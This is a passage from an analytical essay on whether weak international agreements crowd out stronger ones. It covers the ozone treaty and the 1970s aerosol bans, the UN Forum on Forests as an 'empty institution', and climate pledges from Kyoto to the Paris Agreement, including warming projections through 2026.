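President Reagan also had economic reasons to agree. His advisers calculated that doing nothing would cost far more than banning the main chemical would cost industry (National Security Archive, 2024). Some members of his administration still fought the treaty, and he overruled them.

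This explains why the United States wanted a treaty, but not why Europe accepted one. The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and Benedick recalls finding an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer of CFCs. The trade restrictions may have helped change Europe's position, because exporters would have lost access to large markets if their governments had stayed out of the treaty.

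Writers disagree most about substitutes for CFCs. Dialogue Earth argues that technology came before policy, because the largest producer, the American company DuPont, had identified a leading alternative in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. DeSombre argues that no ready substitutes existed for most uses. DuPont stopped looking for them around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when regulation seemed likely, and many of the products that emerged cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. Both accounts can be true, since DuPont knew of a promising chemical but had no reason to develop it while customers could buy CFCs much more cheaply. The prospect of regulation gave DuPont a guaranteed market for a replacement, and regulation was easier to accept because people knew a replacement was possible.

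Most rich countries then phased out the chemicals faster than the protocol required. Downs and colleagues warn that such a good record could mean the treaty required little. But DuPont's decision to abandon its research is evidence of what would have happened without regulation, and suggests that the protocol had real depth.

DeSombre gives the convention some of the credit. She argues that governments got a stronger and earlier agreement than they would have if they had waited to negotiate until they were ready for serious cuts. Starting in 1985 let them build up research and working relationships while they still disagreed about whether CFCs were dangerous. Opponents also don't seem to have argued that the convention had already dealt with the problem. In Benedick's account, they said that the science was speculative and that alternatives were unavailable or too expensive.

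The convention may still have made only a modest difference. If the Vienna conference had failed, UNEP's governing council, which had called it, could have asked the working group to carry on. The pressure from the Senate and the courts came from American politics. Some kind of protocol was likely by the end of the decade, particularly after the findings of March 1988. The convention probably brought it forward to 1987 by keeping reluctant governments in a negotiation with a deadline, so the parties already had a treaty to tighten when the evidence arrived.

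### The aerosol bans of the late 1970s

The move away from CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, an earlier and smaller step, is a better place to look for crowding out. Spray cans were the most visible use of CFCs and the easiest for consumers to give up. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large American manufacturer, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays, as NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records. Federal agencies ordered an end to most aerosol uses in March 1978, and several other countries imposed their own bans. By the time the American phase-out began that October, companies had already switched many products to other gases or to pumps. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) reports that yearly CFC emissions from aerosols had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973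 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of at least 40% before the federal ban took effect.

The ban seems to have relieved public pressure. Robert Rabin, a law professor who had worked at the EPA, wrote in 1981 that it "appeared to have met public safety concerns" (Rabin, in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*). Newspapers in the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union printed very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, according to the UN history that Dialogue Earth cites. Meanwhile, the use of CFCs in foams, solvents and air conditioning grew. As with fallout in milk, the authorities had removed the part of the problem that people encountered at home, and most people had little reason to think about the industrial uses that remained.

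The regulators kept working, however, and held a public meeting on refrigeration, foams and solvents in October 1977, before they had issued the final aerosol rule. Congress had just instructed the EPA to sponsor research, report back and regulate any unreasonable danger to the ozone layer. It also required NASA to report on ozone science every two years. In October 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze all American CFC production, using permits that companies could trade, and to make deep cuts later if other producing countries did the same. Rabin remarks that students of regulation might instead have expected a period of neglect after the aerosol ban.

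The agency did not carry out this plan. Lower estimates of ozone loss and a change of government are more likely reasons than the aerosol ban. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that continued emissions at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer. By early 1981 newer data suggested a loss of about 10%. By 1984 the Academy thought that total ozone might even rise by 1%, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account in a magazine that generally opposes regulation. The Reagan administration, which was eager to deregulate, took office three months after the EPA proposed the freeze. These changes could have stopped the freeze even if the public had still been worried about spray cans.

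The ban also probably didn't displace anything stronger in 1978. Lambright (2005), in *NASA and the Environment*, calls it the strongest regulation possible at the time. The ban might have delayed wider controls in the early 1980s, but its effect on them is hard to separate from that of the falling estimates. It had not reduced emissions enough to settle whether more regulation was needed. Interest in regulation later revived, partly because, as the National Academies note, world production of CFCs had begun to grow again.

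The ban could have either encouraged or discouraged action abroad. EBSCO credits it with making other nations more willing to discuss ozone, and European governments responded with a partial cut in aerosols and a freeze on production capacity. But Rabin warned that if the United States then made deep cuts alone, foreign producers might decide the problem was now small enough to ignore. This was one argument for offering a freeze first and making larger cuts conditional on what others did.

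### Which conditions other negotiations could copy

The design of the talks helped in the ozone case. The Vienna conference assigned a working group to write a particular treaty by a particular year, so a government that wanted to stop had to object openly, as Japan did. In a forum without such a mandate, like the one the United Nations later created for forests, supporters of a treaty must first persuade everyone to start negotiating. The protocol also kept the process going by requiring an expert assessment at least every four years and letting a majority act on it. The American laws of 1977 similarly kept officials responsible for the subject after public attention had moved on.

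Other conditions depended on the chemicals. Only a handful of companies made CFCs, including five in the United States, so governments could control supply by checking those companies' sales records. The same companies could profit from making the replacements. The substitutes were expensive per pound, but the transition cost much less than industry had predicted. Some users found that they could do without CFCs, and AT&T began cleaning circuit boards with a compound made from citrus fruit. Where the old chemicals remained cheaper, governments could raise their price. A tax that the United States introduced in 1990 had tripled the price of many of them by the middle of the decade.

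If replacing CFCs had been ruinously expensive, governments would have been less willing to let a majority shorten their deadlines, and countries outside the treaty might have accepted the trade restrictions rather than join. Helping poorer countries would also have cost donors much more. The climate convention of 1992 likewise provided for later protocols, but it dealt with emissions from fuels used throughout the economy.

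## The United Nations Forum on Forests

Governments discussed a global forest treaty for ten years before they agreed in 2000 to create the United Nations Forum on Forests, and they still have no treaty. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov, who attended the talks, argues that governments deliberately designed the forum to produce nothing and then used it as an excuse for doing nothing more. Critics of the 1963 test ban complained mainly about its consequences, but Dimitrov also makes a claim about intent, which requires evidence of what the negotiators were trying to do.

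### Ten years of talks

The leading industrial countries called for a forest convention at their Houston summit in 1990. Two years later, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments signed conventions on climate change and biodiversity but could agree only on a list of principles for forests, with the words "non-legally binding" in its title. Two temporary UN bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Forests and then the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests, continued the talks from 1995 to 2000. They produced non-binding proposals for action, more than 270 of them according to the *Summary report, 16–27 May 2005* (2005) of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks.

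Canada led the countries that wanted a binding treaty, with support from Switzerland, Russia and most of the European Union. The United States, which had backed the idea in 1990, led the opposition with Brazil, and most developing countries joined them. Many of these countries saw their forests as a national resource and wanted money and technology from rich countries before taking on new duties.

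Forests are also a harder subject for a treaty than the ozone layer. A few companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, while millions of people clear forests, mostly to farm. In an interview for The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), Dimitrov says that treaties become less necessary, and perhaps less effective, when a problem has weaker effects across borders. A government that keeps its own forests gets many of the benefits whether or not its neighbours do the same, and it can claim that other countries have no say in how it uses them.

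Many environmental groups also opposed treaty talks. They wanted stronger protection for forests, but they expected the talks to produce a weak treaty that would make low standards look legitimate and crowd out something better. Their opposition matters to Dimitrov's argument because it left governments under less public pressure for a treaty than the state of the forests might suggest.

### The compromise of February 2000

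The last session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests in New York ran overnight into Saturday 12 February 2000. According to Dimitrov, time was running out when the American delegation gave an impressive speech about the value of forests and its country's commitment to protecting them, then proposed a permanent UN forum for non-binding discussions. The other delegations disliked the idea because such discussions were unlikely to produce anything, but they all eventually accepted it.

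Dimitrov was there, but he gave this version twenty-one years later, and it leaves out an earlier proposal. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 February 2000* (2000) records that the two co-chairs had presented a draft that would create a permanent UN Forest Council. This was a week before the final night, so the American proposal probably did more to settle what kind of body it would be than to introduce the idea of a permanent one.

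The hardest question was whether the new body would lead to a treaty. Canada wanted a commitment to open full negotiations, but the United States and Brazil would not give one. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) formally created the forum that October with a compromise resolution. Within five years, the forum was to consider whether to recommend "the parameters of a mandate for developing a legal framework" for forests of every kind (reprinted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, FAO 2001).

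This wording puts many steps between the forum and a treaty. The forum would first have to discuss the parameters and decide to recommend some. ECOSOC would then have to pass them to the General Assembly, which would have to turn them into a mandate before anyone could start negotiating. The phrase "legal framework" also leaves open whether the result would be legally binding.

Both sides could nevertheless present the paragraph as a victory. Treaty supporters had a deadline and the word "legal", while their opponents had promised only to think about it. Down To Earth's *United Nations* (2000), a report in an Indian environmental magazine, reported that governments had agreed to set up a permanent UN body to protect forests. It described them as closer to treaty talks, though not as close as Canada wanted.

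The forest resolution set a date only for considering whether to recommend terms under which work on an agreement might begin, whereas the resolution that accompanied the Vienna Convention on ozone had set a target year for a finished protocol.

### What governments left out in 2001

On paper, the resolution gave the forum fairly broad functions. It was to provide a place for "continued policy development and dialogue", help raise money and monitor progress. At the forum's first working session, in June 2001, governments decided what this would mean in practice. The table compares the resolution with the programme and plan of action in the UN Forum on Forests' *Report on the organizational and first sessions* (2001).

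| Subject | Resolution of October 2000 | Decisions of June 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | The forum helps to "mobilize and generate" money | It invites other organizations to look for funds, and an expert group will study the matter |
| Targets | The forum assesses progress at every level | Each country sets its own priorities, targets and timetable |
| Reporting | Governments report, and the forum considers what more to do | Governments report voluntarily |
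| Legal framework | The forum considers it within five years | The forum considers it at its fifth session, in 2005 |

The plan of action's overall target for 2005 was "progress" on the existing proposals and towards sustainable forest management. The plan did not specify how much progress or how to measure it.

Dimitrov says that delegations negotiated the forum's mandate word by word. They ensured that the forum could not make forest policy, carry it out or fund anyone else's. The countries that wanted a treaty helped impose these limits, probably because a capable voluntary forum would have been a good argument against a treaty at the five-year review. Their later behaviour fits this motive. In 2005 Norway told the forum that the voluntary arrangement had failed to slow deforestation and that a binding treaty would strengthen political commitment. Some of these countries also had a financial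 motive, because they were rich and would have had to pay for any new fund.

If this explanation is right, opponents of a treaty weakened the forum to keep it from making rules, and supporters weakened it so that its success would not make a treaty look unnecessary.

Preparations for the treaty discussion then moved slowly. The 2001 session called for three groups of experts, on monitoring, finance and the possible legal framework. ECOSOC (2003) scheduled the monitoring and finance groups to meet that December but put off choosing a date for the legal framework group. That group met for four days in September 2004, according to the UN Forum on Forests' *Consideration with a view to recommending the parameters of a mandate* (2004). By then the forum had held four of its first five sessions, and the review was eight months away.

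### Dimitrov's theory of empty institutions

Dimitrov uses the term "empty institution" for an international body that is designed to be weak. Its rules prevent it from making policy, although from outside it looks like a policy agreement. Many other international bodies are weak because their members compromised, ran out of money or lost interest. Dimitrov's theory has three hypotheses, and each needs different evidence.

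*Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov 2005) argues that a norm of environmental multilateralism leads governments to create such bodies when talks fail. Governments feel obliged to deal with environmental problems together, so they won't openly abandon a failed negotiation. They create a hollow body instead, and nearly all of them join it.

The second hypothesis is that the new body hides the failure of the forest talks. Dimitrov argues that if the talks had ended with nothing, the public and campaign groups would have known it and kept pushing. A new UN organization with an impressive name makes it look as if governments have agreed on something.

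The third is that governments then resist further demands by saying that an institution already exists and nothing else is needed. Besides calling the forum useless, Dimitrov calls such bodies "decoy" institutions, whose function is to pre-empt governance. He is describing pressure relief that governments intend.

Dimitrov draws on twenty-one negotiating rounds and on interviews with forty-four diplomats and policymakers. Such evidence can reveal details missing from a final text, such as who proposed a phrase and who insisted on removing it. Governments had denied the forum the authority to deal with policy proposals, and Dimitrov reports that delegates later cited this limit in its mandate as a reason to reject them.

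Interviews and observation are weaker evidence of what would have happened without the forum, because nobody could observe that. They also leave some doubt about motive, since a delegate who deletes a phrase about finance may want an empty institution or may just have instructions not to spend money. Dimitrov himself calls the evidence preliminary.

Dimitrov's second example is the Commission on Sustainable Development, which the UN created after the Rio summit to review progress on the summit's action plan. It met regularly and issued recommendations, but it had no power to make or carry out policy. The forest forum inherited some of its working practices. The commission is a less useful test of crowding out because governments were not negotiating a sustainable development treaty that it could have displaced. The UN replaced it in 2013 with another body that reviews voluntary national reports.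 Dimitrov's third example is the Copenhagen Accord, the 2009 climate text.

### The five-year review and the 2007 instrument

The forum held its promised review in New York in May 2005. The experts on the legal framework reported that a binding treaty and a voluntary arrangement would need many of the same components. A treaty would add a legal duty to report and send a stronger signal that forests were a global priority.

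The European Union, Canada, Norway and South Korea wanted a binding treaty. China supported one, provided that it respected national sovereignty, and Argentina preferred one. The United States complained that the existing arrangement had failed to put forests high on the political agenda, but it wanted the replacement to be non-binding too. Brazil rejected a treaty, numerical targets and even a voluntary code of conduct. Nigeria also opposed a treaty, and both countries said that governments should strengthen the forum instead.

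The European Union had asked for targets that anyone could check, such as halving the rate of global deforestation by 2015 and doubling the area of forest under sustainable management. Delegates provisionally agreed on four broad goals without numbers, and agreed in principle to negotiate a voluntary code or understanding later. They could not agree on the rest, and the session ended without a negotiated outcome.

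In 2006 governments adopted four goals: to reverse the loss of forest cover, increase the benefits people get from forests, expand protected and sustainably managed areas, and reverse the decline in aid. But according to ECOSOC's *Outcome of the sixth session of the United Nations Forum on Forests* (2006), they agreed only to work for progress towards them by 2015. National measures and reports remained voluntary.

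The forum effectively settled the treaty question in April 2007, when it adopted a "non-legally binding instrument" on all types of forests. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Seventh Session of the United Nations Forum on Forests* (2007) reports that nearly 600 participants met for two weeks to negotiate it. In 2015 governments renamed it the UN Forest Instrument. The new title omits "non-legally binding", although the instrument's legal status did not change. This slightly supports Dimitrov's view that such agreements are meant to look like more than they are.

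### Whether the forum blocked a treaty

The main problem with claiming that the forum crowded out a forest treaty is that the treaty was blocked before the forum existed. The United States and Brazil led the opposition in the 1990s and still opposed a treaty in 2005, and nothing they said at the review suggests that they would have accepted one without the forum.

The forum's rules were not the main obstacle either. The 2000 resolution gave every member a vote, so a majority could in principle have recommended treaty talks over American and Brazilian objections. But most developing countries opposed a treaty, so its supporters probably lacked a majority. Even if they had won a vote, Brazil could still have refused to sign the resulting treaty.

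Dimitrov's first hypothesis is that a norm kept governments from walking away from the talks. If so, and they had not created the forum in 2000, they would probably have set up another temporary body, as they had done twice in the previous five years, rather than admit that the talks had failed. The forum would then have replaced more talks among the same coalitions, with little prospect of a treaty.

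The evidence that the forum hid the failure from the public is mixed. In 2000, Down To Earth told its readers that the UN would have a body to protect forests, which is the impression Dimitrov has in mind. Specialists were less convinced. World Rainforest Movement's *United Nations Forum on Forests*, a campaign group's report on the 2004 session, accused government delegates of spending two weeks "pretending to address the problems". In 2005, Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms* described the forum as ailing. The groups best placed to demand more from governments had not been fooled, and many of them had never wanted treaty talks. There is little sign that the forum reduced public demand for a treaty.

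There is better evidence that governments used the forum to resist stronger proposals. Brazil and Nigeria proposed a stronger forum instead of a treaty, and Dimitrov describes delegates citing the forum's mandate for the same purpose. Both countries might have refused a treaty anyway, but the forum made it easier to refuse while appearing constructive.

The forum may also have delayed the push for a treaty. The programme adopted in 2001 postponed discussion of a legal framework until 2005, which gave treaty supporters a reason to wait. Some had lowered their demands by then. At the review, Switzerland, which had supported a treaty in the 1990s, asked for a voluntary code, and Russia asked for a stronger version of the existing arrangement. New Zealand noted that a treaty did not have enough support. Five years of voluntary work may have made a voluntary result seem normal, or these governments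 may have concluded that the United States and Brazil would never agree. China supported a treaty in 2005, which is evidence against a general loss of support.

Canada, the European Union and the other treaty supporters could have made a treaty among themselves, without their opponents' agreement, and admitted more countries later, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend for deep agreements. Such a treaty could have covered the great northern forests of Canada and Russia, but it would have left out Brazil and most of the tropics, where deforestation was worst. The five-year promise might explain why they did not try this in 2000, but not why they still did not try after 2005, when the review had failed. Apparently, they either did not want a treaty without the main tropical countries or did not want a treaty strongly enough to make one this way.

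The forum therefore probably delayed discussion of a treaty by a few years and gave opponents of a treaty a useful argument, but it is unlikely to have prevented one that governments would otherwise have made. Because the forum required almost nothing of governments, it had little direct benefit to offset even a small loss.

### The forum in 2026

The forum is still the only UN body open to every country that deals solely with forests. The first goal of its strategic plan to 2030 is to reverse the loss of forest cover worldwide. It also runs a network that has helped 39 countries look for forest finance since 2015. "Empty" is therefore slightly too strong a description of the forum today. It makes policy by agreeing on goals and plans, though nobody has to carry them out.

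The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026) describes a forum whose duties are growing while its resources shrink. For the latest cycle, 48 countries, fewer than a quarter of the members, submitted voluntary reports, down from 52 in the previous cycle. The forum needs these reports to judge whether countries are meeting its goals. Voluntary contributions to its trust fund fell by 53% in 2025. The United States, once a leading donor, appeared at the 2026 session only to distance itself from the election of an Iranian vice-chair.

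One participant thought that the forum struggled to attract money partly because of its status as "a talk shop". It does not carry out projects, so it cannot receive money from the large environmental funds that pay for them. The limits that governments put on its mandate at the start have made it harder to give the forum a larger role later. Donors have instead already pledged 6.7 billion dollars to the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, a separate fund launched at the 2025 climate conference. These pledges suggest that the forum has not stopped governments from acting on forests outside it.

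The 2026 negotiations are also a clear example of how weak language lasts. Delegates could not agree on four paragraphs, including one on deforestation, so the officers running the session wrote compromises, mostly from wording governments had accepted before. When the European Union tried to change the result, eleven countries urged it not to reopen the text, and it gave way. It then asked that nobody treat the disputed paragraphs as a precedent, in the forum or elsewhere.

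The world's forests shrank by 40 million hectares in ten years, an area roughly the size of Paraguay. That figure alone is little evidence of the forum's effect, because the loss might have been as large without it. Governments will review the whole arrangement in 2030, and they have begun to argue about how to prepare. Malaysia has suggested a stronger framework, similar to those of the biodiversity and climate conventions.

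## Climate pledges from Copenhagen to Paris

The climate convention of 1992 set the general aim of avoiding dangerous warming and, like the ozone convention, left specific duties to later protocols. The first protocol, adopted in Kyoto in 1997, was a hard agreement that set binding limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions and a penalty for exceeding them. In Paris in 2015, governments chose pledge-and-review instead. Critics say that voluntary pledges crowded out binding targets. There was no forest treaty for pledges to replace, but the Kyoto Protocol was already in force when governments turned to climate pledges, so its record shows how well binding targets were working by then.

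### The Kyoto Protocol's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol limited each industrial country's average emissions in 2008–2012. Together the limits came to about 5% below the 1990 level. The European Union had to cut by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. A country could meet its limit partly by buying allowances from another country or by paying for projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. If it still exceeded the limit, it had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, and could not sell allowances in the meantime.

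This penalty was weaker than it looked because it was deducted from a country's next target, which governments had not yet negotiated. A government that expected a penalty could ask for a looser target, refuse to accept any new target, or leave the protocol.

The Kyoto Protocol also set no emissions limits for developing countries, including China, which overtook the United States as the largest emitter in the following decade. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also committing developing countries. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. As Spak (2010) notes, the protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States, then the world's largest emitter.

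Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol but did little to meet its target. In 2006 a new government said the target could not be met, and a year later it adopted a weaker one. In December 2011 Canada announced that it would withdraw, which meant it did not have to buy allowances to cover its excess emissions. Canada gave up on its target before governments made their first voluntary pledges in Copenhagen in 2009, which suggests that Kyoto was failing before there was a substitute. The withdrawal does not show this on its own, because it came two years after those pledges.

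All the countries that retained their Kyoto Protocol targets met them, though several had to buy allowances or credits. This would not reassure Downs and colleagues, because the countries facing the highest costs had stayed out or left. Japan and Russia then refused targets for 2013–2020. The remaining countries adopted new targets in a 2012 amendment, but they produced less than 15% of world emissions. Ratification was so slow that the amendment entered into force only on the last day of 2020.

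Some of this decline may have happened because governments already had pledges they could rely on instead. But Kyoto left most of the world's emissions without a limit from the beginning, because the United States refused to ratify it and developing countries were exempt.

### Preparing for Copenhagen

Kyoto's targets ran out in 2012. In 2007, governments agreed to settle what would follow at a conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. Environmental groups expected a legally binding treaty, according to Spak. Dimitrov attended the conference as a government delegate.

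By his account, delegations gave up on a treaty about a month before the conference opened and began to plan a text that would look like a success. One European delegation argued that governments should instead let the conference fail openly, because failure would increase public pressure for a real agreement, but the others did not take its advice.

Critics usually infer from what happened after an agreement that it relieved public pressure. In this case, if Dimitrov's account is right, diplomats discussed this effect beforehand and chose the text partly for how it would affect the public. He is only one witness, however, and his account shows what the diplomats expected rather than how voters would have reacted.

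A treaty was probably out of reach in 2009. American Diplomacy's *The Best of a Bargain in Copenhagen* (2010) explains that American negotiators could offer no more than the 17% cut in a bill before the Senate, and that every other delegation knew it. The Americans could hardly demand more from others than their own country could deliver. The 17% was measured from 2005 and amounted to only about 4% from 1990, less than the United States had accepted in Kyoto. The Senate never voted on even that bill, and a treaty would have needed a two-thirds majority there. China and India refused binding limits on their emissions.

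On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points of the Copenhagen Accord, a three-page document with appendices. It recognized the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, invited countries to list their own targets or actions in the appendices, and promised that rich countries would raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. The ozone conference in Vienna had set a deadline for a binding treaty. An earlier draft of the accord also set one, for 2010, but negotiators removed it.

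Dialogue Earth reported that the consultancy Ecofys estimated the targets on offer would lead to 3.5°C of warming. It also reported that an American advocacy group thought the accord would help shift politics in the United States, where opponents had long complained that emerging economies were doing nothing. Dimitrov (2010) calls the accord a weak agreement "designed to mask the political failure" to produce a treaty.

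### What followed the failure to adopt the accord

The conference could adopt the accord only by consensus, and six countries refused, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu. Some objected that a few large countries had written the text without them, and Tuvalu said that a limit of 2°C would not save low-lying islands. So the conference only "took note" of the accord, and newspapers around the world reported a failure.

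Dimitrov argues that this failure forced governments to keep negotiating, because they had no adopted agreement to present as a solution. Yet in his interview for The Ecopolitics Podcast, he also counts the accord among the empty institutions that governments use as an excuse. Both claims can be true if the accord would have been a much better excuse had all governments adopted it.

The episode partly tests crowding out, because a few governments unexpectedly blocked an easy agreement that was ready for adoption. The talks continued, as Dimitrov's theory predicts. In 2011 governments agreed in Durban to negotiate a new agreement "with legal force" for all countries by 2015, and they met that deadline in Paris.

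Governments adopted most of the Copenhagen Accord at Cancún in December 2010, when they wrote the 2°C limit, the pledges and the promise of money into formal UN decisions over Bolivia's objection. Within a year they agreed on a new negotiating mandate, so adopting a weak text was not enough to end the search for a stronger one. Kyoto's first commitment period ended in 2012, which gave governments a reason to keep negotiating regardless of what had happened in Copenhagen.

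The European delegation's prediction also did poorly. Newspapers wrote much less about climate change in 2010 than in 2009, and the US Senate abandoned its climate bill that summer. Open failure seems to have discouraged people at least as much as it mobilized them, although the financial crisis also distracted them. Blocking the accord's adoption may have saved the negotiations, but the agreement that governments eventually reached kept the accord's central idea, that each country chooses its own target, and did not make those targets binding.

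Dimitrov (2010), in *Inside Copenhagen*, calls the summit's outcome worse than the worst case his delegation had prepared for. He did not think the outlook for climate policy as a whole was bleak, however, because regional, national and local policies were gaining speed. An analyst who looks only at treaties may therefore overstate how much action a weak agreement displaces.

### Which duties bind under the Paris Agreement

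The Paris Agreement of December 2015 is a legally binding treaty, but the binding duties mostly concern procedure:

| Subject | What the agreement requires | What each country decides |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Submit a pledge every five years and take domestic measures aimed at meeting it | The size and type of the target |
| Later pledges | Each "will represent a progression" beyond the last | How much stronger to make it |
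| Reporting | Report emissions and progress towards the pledge | Some details, for poorer countries |
| Money | Developed countries provide finance | How much to give |
| Enforcement | A committee of experts helps countries comply but cannot punish them | How to respond |

Pledges under the Paris Agreement are officially called nationally determined contributions. A country that submits one and takes measures to meet it does not automatically break the treaty if it misses its target, whereas missing a target under the Kyoto Protocol was itself a breach.

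The agreement is supposed to become stronger through a five-year cycle. Countries submitted their first pledges around 2015, the second round came in 2020 and 2021, and the third was due in 2025. Two years before each new round, the parties conduct a "global stocktake", which compares their combined efforts with the agreement's goals. The first ended in 2023. Each government is meant to take the result into account when it writes its next pledge. Because the stocktake does not criticize individual countries, a government can accept that the combined effort is too small without accepting that its own pledge is too weak.

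A change in the final hours shows how much the United States shaped the form of the agreement. The last draft said that developed countries "shall" lead by adopting economy-wide targets. American lawyers objected that a binding duty would require Senate approval, which would have failed. The conference changed the word to "should", and the secretariat presented this to delegates as correcting a mistake. President Obama could then join without a Senate vote. The change weakened the text to suit the most reluctant party, but the alternative was probably an agreement without the United States, as Kyoto had been.

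The agreement's best-known provision is its goal of keeping warming well below 2°C while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) examined whether such goals have changed policy. They searched nearly 700 environmental agreements for goals that were specific, ambitious and not legally binding, and found them in 80 treaties, which they grouped into eight policy areas. For each area, they asked whether governments had set up ways to measure progress and had then made costly changes they would not have made otherwise.

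Only two areas passed, the ozone layer and acid rain in Europe. In both, the goals seem mainly to have encouraged governments that already wanted to act, or led a few more to join them, and had little effect on reluctant ones. Benveniste and colleagues treat these two cases as an upper limit, because the goals could have influenced policy there but did not necessarily do so. The study is good evidence that the 1.5°C goal alone will not achieve much, but weaker evidence about the Paris Agreement as a whole, because it excludes by design the effects of reporting duties and regular negotiations, on which the agreement mostly relies.

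### Projected warming after three rounds of pledges

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with the temperature goals every year. Its October 2026 report estimates that the world will warm by 2.6°C this century if countries keep their latest pledges in full, and by 2.8°C if they only continue current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Recent estimates have moved in both directions:

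| UNEP report | If countries keep their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The improvement in 2025 was smaller than it looks. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* attributed 0.1°C of it to changes in method and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C.

The longer trend is more encouraging. Projected warming was 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by the Dutch government research agency PBL. Governments prefer a higher starting point. The agreement "is working", according to a draft of the COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) at the November 2026 climate conference in Turkey, which cited a fall from more than 4°C "according to some projections". Expected warming has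 therefore fallen by roughly 0.5–1.5°C, depending on the starting point.

Most of the fall in projected warming came early. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years. It projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, slightly more than the 2.6°C the Tracker projected from 2021 to 2024, though it attributes the rise mostly to updated data. If governments also met their long-term promises to reach net zero emissions, projected warming would fall to 1.9°C, but many of those promises have no policies behind them yet.

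Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since. The world still emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as the 2024 record. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary.

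The new pledges would cut world emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. Holding warming below 2°C would take a cut of about 24%, and the lowest path back to 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible would take 45%. The UN's climate secretariat estimates an even smaller cut from the pledges, to 6% below the 2019 level by 2035, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. That cut is much smaller than the secretariat estimated the previous year because the United States had left.

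The duty to file a pledge is binding and easy to meet, but many governments were late. Only 13 of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline. By the end of September 2025, 64 had filed or announced a new pledge (Tandon and Keating 2025, in *UNEP*). According to the Turkish draft, the number had reached 167 by 18 November 2026, more than four fifths of the parties. Late filing brought no penalty, and the high final count suggests most governments still want to be seen taking part.

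The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, having first withdrawn in November 2020 and rejoined three months later. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming. Governments had designed the agreement largely so that the United States could join without Senate approval, which also let a later president leave the same way. Other large emitters did not leave, and most filed new pledges after President Trump had announced the withdrawal.

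None of these figures shows what would have happened without the Paris Agreement. UNEP says the agreement played a key role in lowering projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). But solar panel prices were already falling quickly before 2015, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories, and China's rapid emissions growth had also slowed by then. The agreement may have encouraged investors by showing where policy was heading. It probably deserves credit for part of the improvement, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

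### The case that pledges replaced enforcement

The political scientist Peter Jacques, writing in The Cairo Review's *COP27*, calls Paris "an empty institution, par excellence". He argues that governments designed it to suit even the most reticent states, since they only have to say what they will cut and then report on it. The "progression" in each new pledge could be the slightest improvement on the previous one. He contrasts Paris with the ozone treaty.

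"Empty" is too strong a word for the Paris Agreement by Dimitrov's definition, because the agreement's rules do not exclude making policy and its reporting duties are real. According to the Turkish draft, there have been 140 first progress reports and 112 expert reviews of them. Dimitrov himself has praised the Paris conference as a diplomatic success. Jacques's claim that the agreement has little guaranteed depth is better supported, because each government can set as easy a target as it likes.

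Other critics worry more that voluntary targets have become normal. When Kyoto's second period ended in 2020, no group of countries negotiated a third. Talks under the Paris Agreement concern reporting, what to finance and the wording of collective aims, and proposals for penalties are no longer on the agenda. Officials who joined the talks after 2015 have worked only with voluntary national targets. After each disappointing review, the usual response is to ask for better pledges in the next round. In 2025, UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said countries had made three attempts to deliver what they promised in Paris and had been "off target" each time, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*.

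One would see this under normalization, but also if enforceable targets had simply become hopeless. The two explanations differ over whether some large emitter would accept enforceable targets if the Paris Agreement did not exist. There is little sign of one outside Europe, where the European Union already enforces emission limits on its members under its own law. Japan, Russia and Canada had turned down new Kyoto targets years before Paris, and the United States and China had never accepted any.

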